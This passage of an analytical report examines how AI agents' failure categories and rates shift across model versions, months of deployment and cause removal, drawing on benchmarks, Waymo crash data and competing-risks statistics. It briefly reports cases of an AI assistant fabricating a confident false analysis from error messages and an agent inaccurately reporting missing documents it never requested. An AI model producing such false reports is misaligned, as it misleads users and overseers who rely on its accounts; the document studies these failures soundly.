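
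These are negative flip rates for an unchanged model. If a developer ran Gemini 4 Argon and its replacement once each, and the replacement failed on 60% of the tasks Gemini 4 Argon had completed, the switch might have caused none of those failures. The repeated runs of the old version described earlier are therefore even more important for agents that rarely succeed.

### Which failures persist across models

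Researchers have compared the failures of different models more often than those of successive versions of the same model. *WorldBench* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in seven languages on office tasks such as updating a spreadsheet and emailing a colleague about it. All the models had the same prompts, tools and 30-step limit. A run succeeded only if the agent completed the task and left every unrelated file unchanged.

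Ranaldi and colleagues gave each failed run one of five labels. Stronger models mostly produced the wrong output, while the smallest ones most often ran out of steps. The out-of-steps label covered 43% of failures for EuroLLM-9B, the weakest model, or 38% of all its runs. How much the step limit mattered is less clear, because EuroLLM-9B reached it in 58% of its runs. Even if every successful run reached the limit, at least 9% of runs must have reached it and failed under another label.

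Damage to unrelated files looks much more stable. The published success figures give the rate at which each model completed the task but changed another file:

| Model | Successful runs | Completed the task but changed another file | Share of completed tasks with such damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.2% | 10.1% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 48.8% | 11.2% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34.6% | 15.7% | 31% |
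| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.1% | 16.8% | 41% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 10.8% | 10.7% | 50% |

The strongest and weakest models have almost the same rate of this failure, but for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro completes many tasks and usually leaves the other files alone. EuroLLM-9B completes few tasks but damages something in half of them. If an update let EuroLLM-9B complete more tasks and it still damaged something in half of them, its rate of this failure would rise. Similar rates therefore don't mean that two models are equally prone to the failure.

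Overall success rate does not explain all the differences in failure profile. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 and Qwen 3 32B each succeeded on 48–49% of tasks, but they reached the step limit in 10%, 17% and 19% of runs, respectively. A developer who switched between them because their scores were nearly equal could end up with a noticeably different profile.

In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) also found large differences between models when they applied MAST to 310 runs in which agents investigated faults in computer systems. Failed runs of Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest of the three models, averaged 2.6 failure modes, compared with 4.7 for Kimi K2 and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B lost track of the conversation in 24% of runs, Kimi K2 in 7% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

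Sebin and colleagues conclude that the stronger model fails in a more isolated way, which makes it easier to repair. This is plausible, but the number of failure modes is a weak measure of how isolated the failures are. More than 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs repeated steps, so a mode can appear in a failed run without causing the failure. Some modes may also result from others. The article's division of modes into fatal and harmless is unsettled, since it puts poor verification in both groups. The difference in loss of the conversation is more convincing, because a model that never loses the original alert cannot fail for that reason.

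Other failures seem to survive large differences in ability. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 runs by Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1, and described four recurring patterns:

- acting before checking, such as guessing the names of database tables
- replacing something missing with a plausible substitute, such as a company with a similar name
- being misled by irrelevant data
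- losing control of a long or complicated run, for example by repeating a malformed tool call

The best evidence concerns irrelevant data. In one scenario, the agent had to add up order values in a database that also held tables it didn't need. DeepSeek V3.1 succeeded in 20 of 30 runs and Granite in 19, although they scored 92.2% and 58.5% on the whole benchmark. All ten of DeepSeek's failures came from multiplying the order value by a price from an unnecessary table, and Granite made the same mistake. The two models differed much more when asked for the average age of customers in a file. Granite failed all 30 runs because it estimated the answer by reading the file, while DeepSeek wrote a program and succeeded every time.

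Roig gives no rate for any of the four patterns, which one person defined while reading the runs. The patterns are also very broad. Two models can both "act before checking" but make mistakes that need different repairs, just as Huang and colleagues found many kinds of failure under "incomplete".

How stable a coding agent's failure profile seems when the model changes can depend on how the failure categories are defined. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten models series of requests to extend the same program. For every model, the most common first failure was breaking something that already worked, usually a feature the agent had added earlier. Such breakages made up 37–55% of first failures and 22–39% of all failures, depending on the model. In Shen, Chen and colleagues' *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), 13 models did similar work, but 87–90% of failures were missed requirements,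 whether the models were strong or weak. Breaking existing features can account for only part of the other 10–13%.

In both studies, one failure category was the most common across models, but it was a different category in each. The most likely reason is that *EvoCode-Bench* counts earlier requests as requirements that still apply, so a labeller could record a broken feature as a missed requirement. The models may well have made the same mistakes in both studies.

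Shen and colleagues also warn that weak models may not get far enough to show certain failures. Each run ended at the first failure, and the weakest group had 57% of its failures in the first fifth of the requests, compared with 14% for the strongest. Later requests often reversed earlier ones, and agents could fail by leaving outdated behaviour in place. A model that fails at the start never reaches those requests, so a better model could show more of these failures even if it handles reversals better.

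The environment can also matter more than the model, as it did for the medical records described earlier. In the same study, by Song and colleagues, the model seemed to make more difference on airline bookings, where one category's share of failures ranged from 21% for GPT-4.1 to 50% for o3. But some of the study's percentages don't match its counts, so this gap is only approximate.

Stronger models seem to run out of steps and lose track of the conversation less often, while mistakes that are easy to make because of the task or its data are more likely to persist. This pattern is tentative because the studies use different categories and none of them varied only the model's ability.

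### Changing the software around the model

A developer can change the profile without changing the model, for example by raising the limit on how many steps an agent can take. When Ranaldi and colleagues raised it from 10 to 30, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate rose from 38.4% to 49.2%, so the lower limit had been ending many runs that could have succeeded. Raising it again to 50 added less than two percentage points for any of the six models they retested. Most agents that ran out of steps at 30 were stuck in loops, and with 50 they either kept looping or failed in some other way. Some failures could therefore move from "ran out of steps" to "wrong output" with hardly any change in the success rate.

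A single instruction can remove a failure that seemed typical of a model. Granite usually guessed the names of tables and columns in Roig's databases, and it succeeded in 13 of 30 runs on one question. When the prompt told it to look up the database's structure first, it succeeded in all 30. Several models guessed names in this way, so a failure that is common across models can still depend on the prompt.

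Comparisons between models often involve different software too. *Multi-step SWE* ran its models in four harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex CLI. A developer who changes both the model and the harness can't tell which one changed the profile without testing the new model in the old harness or the old model in the new one.

### Whether different models tell us about successive versions

Successive versions of a model usually share more of their design and training than models from different companies do, so their profiles might differ less. The pairs of related agents that Huang and colleagues compared offered weak support for this. But the family name is a poor guide to how much has changed between versions. GPT-5 Mini lost about ten times as large a share of its predecessor's correct grades as Gemini 3.8 Flash did.

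DeepSeek version 3.1 has the same architecture as version 3, but it scored 92.2% on Roig's benchmark, while version 3 scored 59.4%, close to Granite's score. Roig attributes the improvement to further training. Comparing the two versions' failures would be a good test of whether categories persist through an update, but Roig read only the newer version's runs.

*EvoCode-Bench* includes two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The score here is the share of requests that an agent completed in at least one of four attempts, averaged over tasks:

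| Type of work | Tasks | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a new system | 13 | 37.4% | 58.8% |
| Improving speed, security or monitoring | 5 | 44.0% | 70.0% |
| Moving an old system to a new design | 5 | 47.9% | 32.3% |
| Adapting to changed requirements | 3 | 66.7% | 42.9% |
| All tasks | 26 | 44.0% | 54.0% |

The new version, Opus 4.7, did better overall but worse on two types of work, as in the opening example. But the drop on changed requirements was less than one task out of three, and the drop on old systems was less than one out of five. Opus 4.7 may have got worse at this work, or it may have failed early in a task or two. The table also groups results by type of task, so it doesn't show whether the new version made different kinds of mistake.

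Comparisons between models are most useful for deciding what to check after an update. If a new version is much stronger, a developer might expect fewer runs to end at the step limit and more to reach the stage where an agent can damage other files. But EuroLLM-9B and Gemini 3.1 Pro differ in size, training data and developer as well as strength, so a developer cannot use the contrast between them to predict how much either category will change when one model gets better.

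Replaying known failures on the new version is more direct. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) replayed five past mistakes by agents that maintained a personal collection of documents and scripts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted each original task three times with the fix for the mistake and three times without it, and finished four of the five tasks. In three of those four, the mistake did not happen even without the fix. In the fourth, the agent again forgot to update a count in the documentation, and an automatic check caught the error every time.

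An old profile would have overstated the rate of at least some of these failures. Whether the newer model caused the improvement is less clear, because Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed only two of the five mistakes on older models, and a mistake that happened once may always have been rare. Three runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 63%, so a developer would need many more runs before removing a fix.

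## How profiles and categories change over months of use

An agent's failures can change over months of use even if the model stays the same. Customers ask for new things, outside services change, and people notice kinds of failure that nobody had named. Records from systems in use should show these changes, but it is harder to calculate failure rates from those records than from test results.

### What field records leave out

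In a test, the developer knows how many runs there were and can check them all. In use, the developer may see only the failures that somebody reported. The number of reports in category k is roughly

R_k = N × r_k × d_k

where N is the number of runs, r_k is the category rate, and d_k is the chance that someone notices and reports such a failure.

Suppose a shop's agent handles 10,000 requests in March and plans badly in 1% of them. Customers report 20% of the bad plans, so the developer receives 20 reports. In April the shop gets 20,000 requests and adds a button for reporting problems, which raises the share of bad plans reported to 30%. The developer now receives 60 reports, although the agent still plans badly in 1% of requests. The developer would also have received 60 if use and reporting had stayed the same as in March and the failure rate had tripled.

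Customers are also more likely to report some categories of failure than others. If they report half of the failures that show an error message but only 5% of those that give a wrong answer, the first kind will appear ten times as common as the second even when both are equally common.

Researchers who study self-driving cars have had the same problem. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* covers 736 crashes but gives a crash rate only for the driverless-taxi company Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available. The researchers estimated that only 22% of the crashes were serious enough for a police report. Comparing all 736 with police records of human drivers' crashes would therefore have made the cars' record look more than four times as bad as it was.

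### What papers and bug reports show

The source of the records can also matter a great deal. These are some of the largest differences that *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* found between its 397 records from research papers and its 1,196 from GitHub, as shares of each collection:

| Failure category | Research papers | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of an outside tool or service | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| Misuse of a tool by the agent | 2.8% | 14.9% |
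| Badly formatted input | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| Misinterpretation of what the agent perceives | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Planning failure | 8.1% | 0.7% |

A developer who forecast failures from the GitHub figures would spend a lot of time on unreliable outside services and almost none on the agent's planning, while one who used the figures from papers would do nearly the opposite.

On GitHub, 77% of the failures happened while the agent was carrying out its task, compared with 31% in papers. The gap stayed between 43 and 47 percentage points when the researchers left out the ten largest projects or weighted the projects differently, so it does not come from a few unusual projects.

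But the researchers say these figures show which failures are visible in each collection, and may not reflect how common they are. A service that stops responding usually produces an error message, which a user can paste into a bug report. A poor plan may produce only a disappointing result, and the user may blame their own request. The GitHub searches also ended in 2025, so the episodes come from older agents.

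### Eight weeks of silent failures

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, looked at failures that no automatic check had caught. They came from a personal assistant that Wu runs, which uses several language models, keeps over 1,000 notes, and sends messages and daily summaries to its user. Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something was failing while every automatic indicator looked normal. Wu and an AI collaborator, Claude, traced each incident to its causes and sorted the incidents into five classes:

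| Class | Incidents | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Environment quirk | 1 | The program is correct, but the computer it runs on behaves unexpectedly |
| Wrong design assumption | 4 | The program relies on something that is not true in use, such as the location of a file |
| Swallowed or diluted error | 5 | A program discards an error or passes it on without its cause |
| Fabrication | 4 | The system turns an error or unclear material into a plausible false report |
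| Omission or blind spot | 8 | Somebody skips a step in setting up a job, or a diagnostic tool fails unnoticed |

In one case of fabrication, a stray character broke a request to a language model. The resulting error messages ended up in a file meant to hold useful notes for another step. The model turned these messages into a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the assistant sent it to the user in a routine digest.

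In all five classes, Wu found signs of the error somewhere in the system that never reached a person in a form they could act on. This happened at least 28 times, including more than once in some incidents. Wu studied only silent failures, so the count can't show how common they are compared with failures that set off an alarm. It also excludes any failure that was still silent when the study ended.

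People discovered about 70% of the failures by reading what the assistant had sent. Failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The one that went unnoticed for 60 days, a failing backup, must have begun before the 55-day study did. A developer who counts failures by the month of discovery may therefore see a rise long after the failures began.

### Whether the classes changed

Wu needed no new class for the last nine incidents, which came after mid-May. This is weaker evidence that the list was complete than it seems, because Wu added or split a class only after two incidents in a row failed to fit, so a single misfit would have left the list unchanged. Even if all nine fitted, the true chance of a misfit could be as high as 28%. Only the two operators classified the incidents, so nobody knows whether other people would have classified them the same way.

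The failures inside the classes did change. Wu describes the early ones as mostly discarded errors, and the middle ones as diluted errors and fabrications. Later ones included a repair that backfired, a program that was meant to retry failed steps but silently stopped about twenty scripts. Wu also found that 67 automatic checks had been running no code for months. The mix seems to have shifted, but Wu counts the failures in each class only for the whole eight weeks, so the size of the shift is unclear.

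It is also unclear whether failures became rarer. Wu says the silent pattern kept appearing at a roughly constant rate, but also that incidents declined after a decision in May to remove duplicate parts of the system. The dates don't obviously show a decline. Thirteen incidents occurred in the roughly five weeks before mid-May, and nine in the two and a half weeks after. A weekly count of the assistant's jobs would help, since more jobs could produce more incidents at the same failure rate.

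Fixing a mistake in one place did not always prevent it from returning. Wu fixed a script that used a piece of code without loading it first, and two days later an automatic tool introduced the same mistake into eight other scripts. Wu then began writing scanners that search all the code for a known type of mistake. By the end of the study, Wu knew of no mistake covered by a scanner that had returned, but some scanners had been running for only a few weeks, and a silent recurrence could have escaped notice.

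Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and judged that the checks already in place could not have fully prevented any of them. This was almost inevitable, because the study would not have included an incident that the checks had stopped. More usefully, 12 of the 15 involved a kind of problem that no check had been designed to cover.

### Failures that fit no category

A labeller who meets an unfamiliar failure can put it in the nearest category, mark it "other", or create a new category. Putting it in the nearest category hides the new kind of failure and inflates the old category's count. Creating a new category can also make an old one appear to change.

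Suppose tool failures end 6% of runs, and a third of them happen because the agent misreads a screen. In June, the developer creates a category for misread screens and uses it only for new runs. The rate of tool failures drops from 6% to 4%, although the agent is no better at using tools. To compare June with May, the developer has to relabel the May failures too. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* relabeled its earlier failures whenever its list of categories changed.

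A developer can also estimate how often unfamiliar failures will appear. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

P(new kind) ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of failures so far and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. To see why this works, imagine removing one failure from the list and asking whether it would be new to somebody who had seen only the others. The answer is yes only if it is the sole example of its kind, which is true of f₁ of the n failures.

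Suppose a developer has read 50 failures: 20 bad plans, 14 wrong tool calls, 9 misread results, 4 runs that ran out of steps, and one each of three other kinds. Based on the three kinds seen only once, the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about 3/50, or 6%, so about three of the next 50 failures should be of kinds not yet on the list. An estimate based on three cases is rough, and the true chance could easily be half or double the estimate.

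The estimate depends heavily on how finely the developer divides the failures. Only one of Wu's five classes has a single incident, so the chance that the next incident needs a new class is about 1/22, or 5%. But Wu says the silent pattern never took the same form twice, and if each of its 28 occurrences counts as its own kind, the estimate is 28/28, or 100%. In Huang and colleagues' fine grouping, 381 of the 961 failures were alone in their group, which gives about 40%, although their adaptive search makes that figure especially rough.

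Good–Turing also assumes that future failures will come from the same conditions as past ones. A more direct check is to freeze a list of failure types and try it on later failures. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* did this with its 65 types, using 69 failure records from papers that appeared between July 2025 and September 2026. All but one record fitted the list. That is a misfit rate of 1.4%, though the true rate could be as high as about 8%. Some unusual failures could also have been placed in the list's general types, which are for failures without enough detail. Because all 69 records came from research papers, the test doesn't show how well the list covers new bug reports.

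### How many failures it takes to find the categories

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how quickly a list of failure types fills up. They studied debates in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers, then revise their own. They used 3,211 failed trajectories to build a taxonomy of six broad categories and 26 more specific labels. For example, one category covers poor group decisions and includes the label for agreeing too early.

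They then drew random samples of different sizes, ten times each, and counted how many of the labels appeared:

| Failed trajectories in the sample | Specific labels found |
|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% |
| 200 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |
| 3,211 | 100% |

Fifty trajectories were enough to find all six broad categories, since one trajectory can have several labels and even the least common category appeared in 14% of trajectories. Rare labels require larger samples. Only 14 of the 3,211 trajectories contained a misread tool result, so a sample of 50 has about a 20% chance of including one.

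The table reaches 100% because Pitre and colleagues made the list from the same 3,211 trajectories. They have better evidence of the list's coverage from 200 trajectories in which annotators described what had gone wrong before seeing the list. Of the errors the annotators described, 93.4% matched a specific label and 98.1% matched a broad category, so the list covers most of what people notice.

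### Why a complete list does not keep rates stable

Even when a list of categories is complete, the rates change with the mix of tasks. In Pitre and colleagues' data, calculation errors appeared in 25.9% of failed debates about financial questions and 2.7% of the others. Missed edge cases appeared in 27.9% of failed debates on one set of programming tasks and 3.0% of those on other tasks.

A change to the system can also change the failure rates while the list of categories stays the same. When Pitre and colleagues let the models look up documents while answering two sets of questions, the overall failure rate fell from 74.6% to 36.4%. Group-decision errors became less common overall, but they made up a larger share of the remaining failures in systems with tools.

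### New settings bring new categories

Microsoft gave four reasons for adding seven categories to its list in June 2026. Three were changes in the technology: open-source agent software had spread quickly, a standard way of connecting models to tools had become common, and agents that operate a computer through its screen had come into ordinary use. The fourth was a year of testing deployed systems. The first list had relied largely on interviews and predictions. The tests confirmed some of those predictions, contradicted others, and revealed unexpected failures.

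Of the seven additions, one covers agents that work through a screen, which had no dedicated category before. Another separates a failure that the first list had not clearly distinguished from a broader one. If a developer adopted both, the screen category could reveal failures that nobody had counted, while the other might only move old failures to a new row. Microsoft also describes some failures as very frequent, but its testers were trying to cause failures, so we can infer little about how often they happen to ordinary users.

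A study's design can also rule out some categories of failure. Earlier studies of agent teams mostly assumed that all the agents worked for the same person or company. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* instead gave each agent its own files, tools and private instructions, and had them communicate through messages. Some agents shared a goal, such as completing legal work, while others had opposing interests, such as a buyer and a seller. The researchers identified 20 kinds of failure from more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios.

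In one run, an agent working on an antitrust case reported that it had not received an expert's report or a spreadsheet. Other agents had both documents, but it had never contacted them. This failure could not happen in the same way if all the agents shared one set of files. It is also hard to detect from outside, because an agent that never asked for a document looks the same as one that is lying about not having it. The researchers had to check the agents' records to find out which had happened.

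Some failures appeared only in larger groups. Agents often submitted their work before other agents had answered their questions, and this became more common as teams grew. Adding agents to a team also frequently disrupted a division of work that had been going well. A company that tested two agents and later used ten could therefore need new categories even if the models stayed the same. The researchers say that their list stabilised over the runs they studied, but it could still be incomplete in a different setting.

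### Driverless cars as a test of stable rates

Waymo's cars are one of the few AI systems in public use with both a known amount of use and regular counts of failures by type, though they are not language-model agents. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. US regulators require it to report every crash in which someone claims an injury, so the counts are probably much more complete than those for agents.

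Waymo's overall injury figures have changed little. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a study of automated driving systems, cites an early comparison in which Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 80% below a human benchmark after 7.1 million miles. Waymo reported a reduction of 82% after 170 million miles, and it was still 82% after 271.3 million.

Some of the pattern across crash types has lasted too. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, compared Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles with human benchmarks across 11 crash types. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, and single-vehicle crashes also showed a significant reduction. In the June 2026 figures, both are more than 95% below the human benchmark.

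But these totals are cumulative, so each new figure includes all the earlier miles. If the rate of crashes with cyclists had doubled between April and June, the total rate would have risen by only about a fifth. Subtracting the total that Waymo published for the end of March from the June total leaves just the latest three months, in which the cars drove 50.7 million miles:

| Type of injury crash | Through March 2026 | Expected April–June at the same rate | Actual April–June |
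|---|---|---|---|
| Front-to-rear | 73 | 16.8 | 15 |
| Secondary | 19 | 4.4 | 4 |
| Intersection | 13 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Lateral | 11 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Cyclist | 9 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Motorcycle | 6 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Pedestrian | 6 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

None of the types differs from its earlier rate by more than chance could explain. The subtraction assumes Waymo did not reclassify older crashes in the meantime. The March and June 2026 figures cover the same five areas, but the set of cities can change between releases. For example, Waymo (2025) left Atlanta out of its combined September 2025 results because it had too few miles there.

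However, the true rates could still have changed substantially. Fifteen front-to-rear crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about half the previous rate to almost one and a half times it. The uncertainty is much greater for the rarer types.

Waymo's cars probably also drove more in places where people crash less often. Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for where its cars drive, and that benchmark fell from 3.9 injury crashes per million miles for the earlier miles to about 3.2 for the new ones. It fell further in the San Francisco Bay Area, from about 7.3 to 4.3. Waymo's own rate fell from about 0.7 to 0.5, and the safer roads could account for more than half of that drop.

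Front-to-rear crashes also show why mileage data matters. They make up 53% of Waymo's injury crashes of the types it lists, compared with 17% in the human benchmark, even though Waymo's rate of such crashes per mile is 48% lower. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares only shares because it covers companies that do not publish their mileage.

Even rates can be misleading when crashes are rare. Waymo's cars had one lateral crash that set off an airbag in the first 220.6 million miles and two in the next 50.7 million, which were driven over three months. The rate rose almost ninefold, but if the true rate had stayed the same, there would still have been about a 9% chance of at least two of the three crashes falling in those three months. Waymo lists seven types of airbag crash, so one jump of this size is not surprising.

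## What happens in theory when one cause of failure is removed

Fixing an agent's planning should reduce planning failures, but it may also change the number of tool failures. Runs that used to end with a bad plan now continue, and some may fail later when the agent uses a tool. The old test results don't show how many, because those runs ended before reaching that point.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs. Sixty fail at planning, and of the 940 that go on, 40 fail at tool use, which leaves 900 successes. The developer then repairs planning completely. The result depends on the 60 rescued runs:

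| What the rescued runs do | Tool failures after the repair | Successes after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| None of them fails at tool use | 40 | 960 |
| They fail as often as the other 940 | about 43 | about 957 |
| All of them fail at tool use | 100 | 900 |

The figure of 43 comes from 40 + 60 × 40/940. The figure of 100 would occur if the 60 runs that had failed from the removed cause were all on tasks too hard for the agent to complete. Removing the most common cause of failure would then produce no additional successes. The original results fit all three outcomes equally well, and a million runs with the same proportions would not distinguish between them.

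### Competing risks

Statisticians call this a problem of competing risks. Several causes could end a life, or a run, and observers see only the one that occurs first. *Competing Risks* (Lindqvist, 2006) traces the subject to Bernoulli's attempt in 1760 to separate the risk of dying of smallpox from other risks of death. Engineers apply the same mathematics to machines that can break in several ways. They can measure time in kilometres or cycles of use, so time in an agent's run can be measured in steps.

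The usual model gives every run a planning failure time and a tool failure time, each being the step at which that failure would occur if the other were impossible. The developer sees only the earlier of the two. Two rates for a cause j follow from this:

- The cause-specific rate, λ_j(t), is the chance that a run still going at step t fails there from cause j, with all the other causes present.
- The hypothetical rate, h_j(t), is the same chance in a world where j is the only cause.

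If we treat tool use as a single stage, its cause-specific rate in the example is 40/940, or 4.3%. The category rate, which counts all runs, is 40/1,000, or 4.0%. The developer needs the hypothetical rate for a forecast, and it could be anything from 4.0% to 10%.

The cause-specific rate can be much higher than the share of runs that end in that type of failure, because it excludes runs that failed for another reason first. If 600 of 1,000 runs failed at planning and 40 of the other 400 failed at tool use, the cause-specific rate for tool use would be 10%, but only 4% of runs would end in a tool failure. Andersen, Abildstrom and Rosthøj, in *Competing risks as a multi-state model*, warn that medical researchers have often confused similar quantities. These researchers treat patients who died of other causes as if they had merely left the study, and present the result as the probability of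 dying from the cause of interest. The result is not that probability for people who still face every cause.

### Tsiatis's theorem

Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that the difficulty is general. Let Q_j(t) be the probability that an individual is still alive at time t and eventually dies from cause j. If the functions Q₁(t), ..., Q_k(t) are smooth, some set of independent failure times, one per cause, produces exactly the same functions. Data on first failures therefore cannot show whether the causes are related.

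The proof builds the independent model directly from the data. Let S(t) be the sum of the Q_j(t), which is the share still alive at time t. The observed cause-specific rates are

λ_j(t) = −Q_j′(t) / S(t)

Now give each cause its own alarm clock, which rings at the rate λ_j(t) whatever the other clocks do. Death comes when the first clock rings. The chance that no clock has rung by time t is

exp(−∫₀ᵗ Σ_j λ_j(u) du) = S(t)

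because the rates add up to −S′(t)/S(t). Deaths from cause j then occur at the rate λ_j(t)S(t) = −Q_j′(t), exactly as in the data. (For an agent, completing the task can count as one more way for a run to end.)

In the repair example, the independent model predicts 43 tool failures. It would have fitted any results perfectly, so its perfect fit to the original results is no evidence for it. Tsiatis notes that researchers often expressed satisfaction when an independent model agreed with their data.

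The mistake can be serious even with unlimited data. In an example that Tsiatis gives, the chance that an animal's two potential death times exceed t₁ and t₂ is

exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.02t₁t₂)

If only the first disease existed, 37% of the animals would live to age 10 (in arbitrary units). An analyst who assumed independence and calculated correctly would estimate 14%.

### How far the forecast can be off

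Arthur Peterson showed in 1976 that the data at least set limits. As Lindqvist gives them, they are

F_j(t) ≤ G_j(t) ≤ F(t)

Here F_j(t) is the share of runs that have failed from cause j by time t, F(t) is the share that have failed from any cause, and G_j(t) is the share that would have failed from j if it were the only cause. For tool failures at the end of the example, the limits are 40/1,000 and 100/1,000, which correspond to the range of 40 to 100 in the table.

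The 40 runs that failed at tool use had no planning failure to repair, so they still fail. The 900 successful runs avoided both kinds of failure, so they still succeed. Only the 60 runs whose planning failures were repaired are uncertain. Any number of them could now fail at tool use, so the total number of failures could be anywhere from 40 to 100, and nobody can narrow that range for a single point in time without further assumptions. The range is as wide as the number of failures repaired, so the forecast is least certain for the largest categories, which developers usually want to fix first.

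Following the runs over many steps can raise the lower limit. Suppose that at each step, 0.4% of the runs still going fail at tool use and 0.6% fail at planning. Assume also that the tool rate would be constant if planning never failed. An example that Lindqvist adapts from earlier work implies that the tool rate without planning failures must then be at least 0.4% and below 1.0%. It can't be lower than 0.4% because hardly any runs have ended in the first few steps, so the tool failures there are close to what they would be without planning failures. Assuming that tool and planning failures are independent gives 0.4%, the most optimistic value in the range.

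Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent Competing Risks and Summary Survival Curves*, narrow the limits with a judgement about how unusual the rescued cases could be. They use a ratio, ρ, which compares the failure rate of cases that another cause has already removed with the rate of those still under observation. If ρ is the same throughout, the number of tool failures after the repair is

40 + 60 × [1 − (900/940)^ρ]

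With ρ = 0 this gives 40, with ρ = 1 it gives 43, and as ρ grows without limit the result approaches 100. A developer confident that ρ lay between 0.5 and 2 could forecast 41 to 45.

Slud and Rubinstein tried this on 167 men from a prostate cancer study who had died of a heart attack, a stroke or a blocked artery in the lung. Assuming the three causes were independent, 31% of the men would have gone 51 months without a fatal heart attack if the other two causes could not have killed them. Peterson's limits put that figure between 17% and 43%. With ρ between a half and two, the range narrows to 26–36%.

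### Why rescued runs may be worse than average

A ratio between a half and two may be too narrow for agents, because a hard task can cause trouble at every stage. Suppose the 1,000 runs consist of 900 easy tasks and 100 hard ones:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Planning failures | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Runs that go on to use tools | 890 | 50 | 940 |
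| Tool failures | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The totals are the same as before, but 50 of the 60 rescued runs are hard tasks, and 40% of the hard tasks that got past planning failed at tool use. If the rescued runs fail as often as other runs of the same difficulty, they add about 20 tool failures, bringing the total to 60. The repair then gains 40 successes instead of 57, and ρ is about 9.

Medical data show the same pattern. Andersen and colleagues followed 5,983 patients who had left hospital after a heart attack. Each extra ten years of age multiplied the rate of sudden cardiovascular death by 1.56, of other cardiovascular death by 2.13, and of death from other causes by 2.06. Patients saved from a cardiovascular death would therefore tend to be older and more likely than average to die of something else.

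An agent's chance of failure depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that solved one programming task nine times in ten and another only once in ten. For these two tasks, a predictor that used only each task's failure rate, and no information about the run, would rank a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one 90% of the time, counting ties as half. The paper also cites earlier work in which a predictor scored 84% on this measure for new programming tasks, using only features known before the run began.

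These figures cover failures of any kind. They make a ρ above 1 likely but don't measure how large it is, because a task that is hard to plan may be easy to carry out once planned. A developer who recorded the difficulty of each task could repeat the calculation in the table, but would still have to assume that planning and tool failures are unrelated among tasks of equal difficulty.

### How the developer removes the cause

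Prentice, Kalbfleisch, Peterson and three other researchers argued in a 1978 paper that estimating failure rates after a cause is removed "is not well posed until a mechanism for cause removal is specified". They also criticised the hypothetical failure times for having no clear physical meaning and requiring assumptions that the data cannot support.

The objection is easy to illustrate with an agent. A developer could eliminate the 60 planning failures in several ways:

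- A person writes the plan whenever the agent would have made a bad one, and the agent carries it out. The 60 rescued runs go on to use tools, so there are 40 to 100 tool failures.
- The software passes those 60 requests to a person, who handles them completely. The agent has 40 tool failures, as before.
- The developer installs a model that plans better and also happens to use tools better. There could be fewer than 40.
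- A new instruction makes the agent look up every relevant record before it plans. The agent now makes many more tool calls, and there could be more than 100 tool failures.

All of these remove planning failures, so there is no single answer to how many tool failures will occur once planning is fixed. Prentice and colleagues recommend working with cause-specific rates, which can be estimated. They accept that sensible extrapolation is sometimes possible once the mechanism is specified.

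Andersen and colleagues similarly suggest calculating what would happen under various assumed rates, such as halving cardiovascular deaths between 40 and 60 while leaving other rates alone. For the agent, halving planning failures and keeping the tool rate at 4.3% gives about 41 tool failures. This shows how much the answer depends on the assumption, but it isn't evidence that the tool rate will stay at 4.3%.

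### What explanatory variables can add

Tsiatis's theorem applies when the data contain only the time and cause of each failure. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) shows that, under certain conditions, the theorem's conclusion no longer holds when the data also include measured features x of each case. For an agent, these features might include the length of a request or the number of orders it mentions.

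In their main model, the chance that the planning failure time exceeds t₁ and the tool failure time exceeds t₂ is

S(t₁, t₂ | x) = K(exp[−Z₁(t₁)φ₁(x)], exp[−Z₂(t₂)φ₂(x)])

Z₁ and Z₂ describe how each risk builds up over time for a standard task. φ₁(x) and φ₂(x) are the factors by which a task's features multiply the two risks. K describes how the two failure times are related. Heckman and Taber, in *Econometric mixture models and more general models for unobservables in duration analysis*, set out the conditions under which the data determine all of these functions:

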